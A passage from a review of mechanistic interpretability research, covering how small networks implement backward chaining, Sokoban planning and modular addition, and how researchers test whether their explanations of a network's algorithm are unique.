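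If a swap has no effect, as predicted, that could also mean the network doesn't use the head. But the network must use at least one of its six heads, because only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. The weights of the head in layer 2 also show that it matches the current node to the ends of arrows. The researchers couldn't analyse the weights of later heads in the same way, because the feed-forward parts between the heads complicate the analysis.

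If the network needs the stored pieces only when the climb is too long, swapping them should change the answer only on long paths. To test this, the researchers replaced the hidden states at the spare positions with states from another tree after layer 4. As expected, this had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five and a large effect on longer ones.

The last two heads must do something besides climb, because swapping their outputs on long paths made the network confidently wrong. The network recovered most of its performance when the researchers left unchanged the contributions that the fallback and the stored pieces depend on.

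### Backward chaining with a limit

A textbook program for backward chaining starts from the goal and repeats one rule until it reaches a known fact. This network has a copy of the rule in each of several layers and stops when it runs out of layers. On paths of up to five steps, it seems fair to say that it implements backward chaining, because its hidden states go through the algorithm's steps in order and each step uses the result of the last. For example, after finding that C is above E, the network uses C to find A. The language models that completed ABA and ABB patterns didn't have to chain steps in this way.

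On longer paths the network is better described as approximating the algorithm. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a reasoner with limited memory to fail on long chains regardless of the names in them. The climbing heads fit this description, but the spare positions don't, because each tends to start from a node with a particular number. One usually starts from node 6, unless that node has no children or appears too late in the input. How much help the network gets on a long path therefore depends partly on how the nodes happen to be numbered.

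The study also doesn't test new names, since all 16 numbers occurred in training. The network trained on arrows in random order, but the researchers analysed only inputs that list the arrows from the bottom of the tree to the top. Preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

The limit on depth disappears if a network can write down each step and read it back. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn through training to find paths this way. One head is enough to write the path from the goal up to the root. It compares the current node with the end of every arrow and scores the match α and everything else 0. With 15 arrows, the match gets about 90 per cent of the attention on the first step if α is 5, and 99.9 per cent if α is 10. Writing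 the path from root to goal takes a second head, which tracks whether the network is still moving up to the root or has reached it and should reverse the path.

The proof covers trees that the network never saw in training, so the network must have learned the rule rather than a list of paths. But the proof's assumptions make the task easier. The input presents each arrow as a ready-made pair, whereas the six-layer network had to construct these pairs. In the single-head case, training also adjusts only the weights that do the matching. The proof shows that gradient descent can find such a procedure, but not that it does so in a large language model.

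### A network that plans

Unlike backward chaining in a tree, Sokoban requires a choice between plans. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network with about 1.3 million parameters plays it. The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning method.

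The network's hidden state includes 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. The researchers found parts of a plan in 59 of them. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later moves.

The plan can be read directly from the network's own channels, without a rotation or trained probe. The researchers only had to correct for grids that were offset by a square or two from the board. Such a simple mapping from channels to plan could be doing much less of the computation credited to the network.

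The plan forms in four overlapping stages:

1. The network marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can grow.
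4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights that extend a path contain the change in position that each push causes. They are part of a transition model, which specifies the state that follows from each action.

To test whether the channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels carried from one move to the next. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Changing the box channels made the network take an alternative move in 86.3 per cent of attempts.

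They tested how the network revises plans on a level where a promising path runs into a wall. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of tested cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers in those channels have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

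The researchers also used the account to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the numbers in the plan faded with distance. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they used it to choose which weights to change, and strengthening all the weights didn't work as well.

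### Whether the planner searches

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for choosing what to explore next and a way of evaluating plans. The first three have fairly clear counterparts in the network. It develops several routes at once, drops some that fail and settles on one, which a collection of memorised responses to positions would not do. The earlier argument that a network has no room to repeat a search routine doesn't apply here, because this network runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its hidden state over to the next move.

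Evaluation is the doubtful component. In training, each extra move slightly reduced the network's reward, but the numbers in the plan channels don't measure a route's length. In one experiment, the network started with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route, but when that route had three squares left instead of two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

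In a 2026 ICLR talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function" and call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. This is reasonable if the strength of a route counts as its score. But Hubinger and colleagues also require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. The network represents the targets and extends routes from them, but it has no known part that scores a finished plan, so the evidence for search is stronger than the evidence for an explicit objective.

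Four other networks from separate training runs developed the same kinds of channels and weights, so the result isn't specific to one network. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, and the researchers can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly can change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Two ways to add on a clock

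Networks that learn the same task don't always learn the same algorithm. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that small transformers represent the numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation. They confirmed this by examining the weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation.

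Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm and show that similar networks can learn another one. The pizza algorithm places the numbers on a circle too, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line. On a twelve-hour clock, with angles measured from 12, it works like this:

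| Pair | Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° lie on the same line through the centre. The last two pairs show the method's weakness. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network can't distinguish their sums. It compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

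A network's confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are if it uses the pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, then removed all but one circle from each. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, as expected under the pizza algorithm, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

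This is the same situation as the adjacent-pairs and alternate-pairs algorithms, except that here trained networks really do differ.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way, and the network outputs the answer that best fits all the groups.

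The two descriptions are compatible, just as a sorting program can implement both bubble sort and a coarser procedure with one step per pass. The abstract algorithm explains what the networks have in common, but we need the more detailed one to predict which pairs a network will get wrong if it loses a circle.

A related case shows how easily researchers can miss an algorithm by describing the hidden state in the wrong way. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method than those that learned addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool used to analyze them, which suits addition but not multiplication. A tool suited to multiplication reveals that the network multiplies by adding exponents. For example, if we divide by 7 and keep the remainder, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The new description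 comes from the structure of the task, so it is much less suspect than one that a computer has fitted to the hidden states.

### Sums from rules of thumb

Large language models may do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced sums to individual neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and favour answers that fit it. They concluded that the models use this "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

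Suppose a model has to calculate 226 − 68. One neuron boosts answers between 150 and 180, another boosts even numbers, a third boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. None of these neurons subtracts 68 from 226, but 158 is the only answer that all four boost.

A bag of heuristics looks a lot like the abstract algorithm for modular addition, but its neurons relate to one another differently. In the small networks, one formula with different settings describes all the neurons and applies to every pair of numbers. Each neuron in a bag of heuristics needs its own description, and nothing guarantees that the neurons' patterns together cover every sum.

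*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a tidier procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, which represents a total by its position on several circles. This account and the heuristics account may partly describe the same neurons, since a neuron that tracks whether a total is even could belong to either. A collection of heuristics could still be doing the adding, because the experiments that copied a total from one kind of question to another don't show that a single rule produces it.

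### Networks with a known answer

When researchers disagree about what a network computes, it helps to test their methods on networks whose algorithm is known. One way to get such a network is to write the algorithm first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to operations a transformer can perform, and Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights. A method that fails to find the program in a compiled network has clearly gone wrong.

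Compiled networks are unusually tidy, however. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the hidden state and adds little that the program doesn't need. InterpBench, a collection of test networks that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is more realistic because its networks are trained. The training, though, rewards them for responding to interchange interventions as a chosen program would, and penalises them if parts with no counterpart in the program affect the output.

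In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva used both ideas to calibrate a method for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks from each.

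The method makes copies of a network, altered in ways that should preserve its algorithm, then tests whether the network's hidden states resemble those of its copies more closely than those of another network. A score near 1 means the comparison can't separate the two networks. Pairs with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged only 0.01. The method could therefore detect both the exact program and the broader family it belonged to.

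A method that works on these networks may still fail on ordinary ones, which are harder to analyze. Nobody trains a language model to keep its variables separate, and it may contain duplicate parts, leftovers from earlier in training and parts that serve several tasks. Still, a method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

A control can be closer to the network under study. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a signal, the network had to either copy a word that had followed an earlier word in the input or ignore the input and give a memorised answer. In six of the networks, removing parts confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. Their method for finding such groups also detected the difference, which gave them some reason to trust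 the method when it found no difference elsewhere.

### Thousands of explanations for six units

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation even when researchers can check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in both of the usual ways.

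Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then labelled the units in each circuit with simple logical operations, such as "both inputs are 1", and accepted any labels that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit could be labelled in 535.8 ways on average, which gave 45,543 labellings in all.

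A search that started from the algorithm tested two ways of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both aligned perfectly with the network under interchange interventions, and the search found 159 alignments in total.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four functions did not clearly reduce it further.

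These totals overstate the disagreement because the same algorithm found in two places is counted as two conflicting explanations, although a network may store the same value twice. A circuit that works alone also doesn't show that the rest of the network was unused, just as one circle in a pizza network doesn't show that the others are unused. And apart from some random noise, XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation is tested on few distinct cases.

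The two aligned algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they have different intermediate steps and the search found them without the elaborate maps used in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a faithful explanation to match a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. This requirement is sensible, but both XOR algorithms seem to meet it.

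Simplicity may not distinguish between competing explanations either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two equally small explanations, so a general preference for smaller explanations gives no reason to choose one over the other. It adds that someone who believes a network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

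### Different circuits, same mechanism

Pretrained language models also have this problem, though perhaps less severely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Other groups could often perform the same function when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less often when it was high.

Two circuits may also look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance, and the researchers could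 exchange hidden states between rare and common words. They concluded that their search had found different parts of the same mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, compared what its own alternative circuits do and found that they were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits work the same way, because they can't tell from how much the circuits overlap.

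Sun and Toneva accept that one algorithm can have many circuits and one circuit many interpretations, so they compare whole sets of implementations. They tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Similarity averaged 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The method doesn't require anyone to propose an algorithm in advance, but for the same reason it can't identify the algorithm the models share. Researchers also have to find a circuit in each network first, to know which parts they can alter without changing the algorithm.
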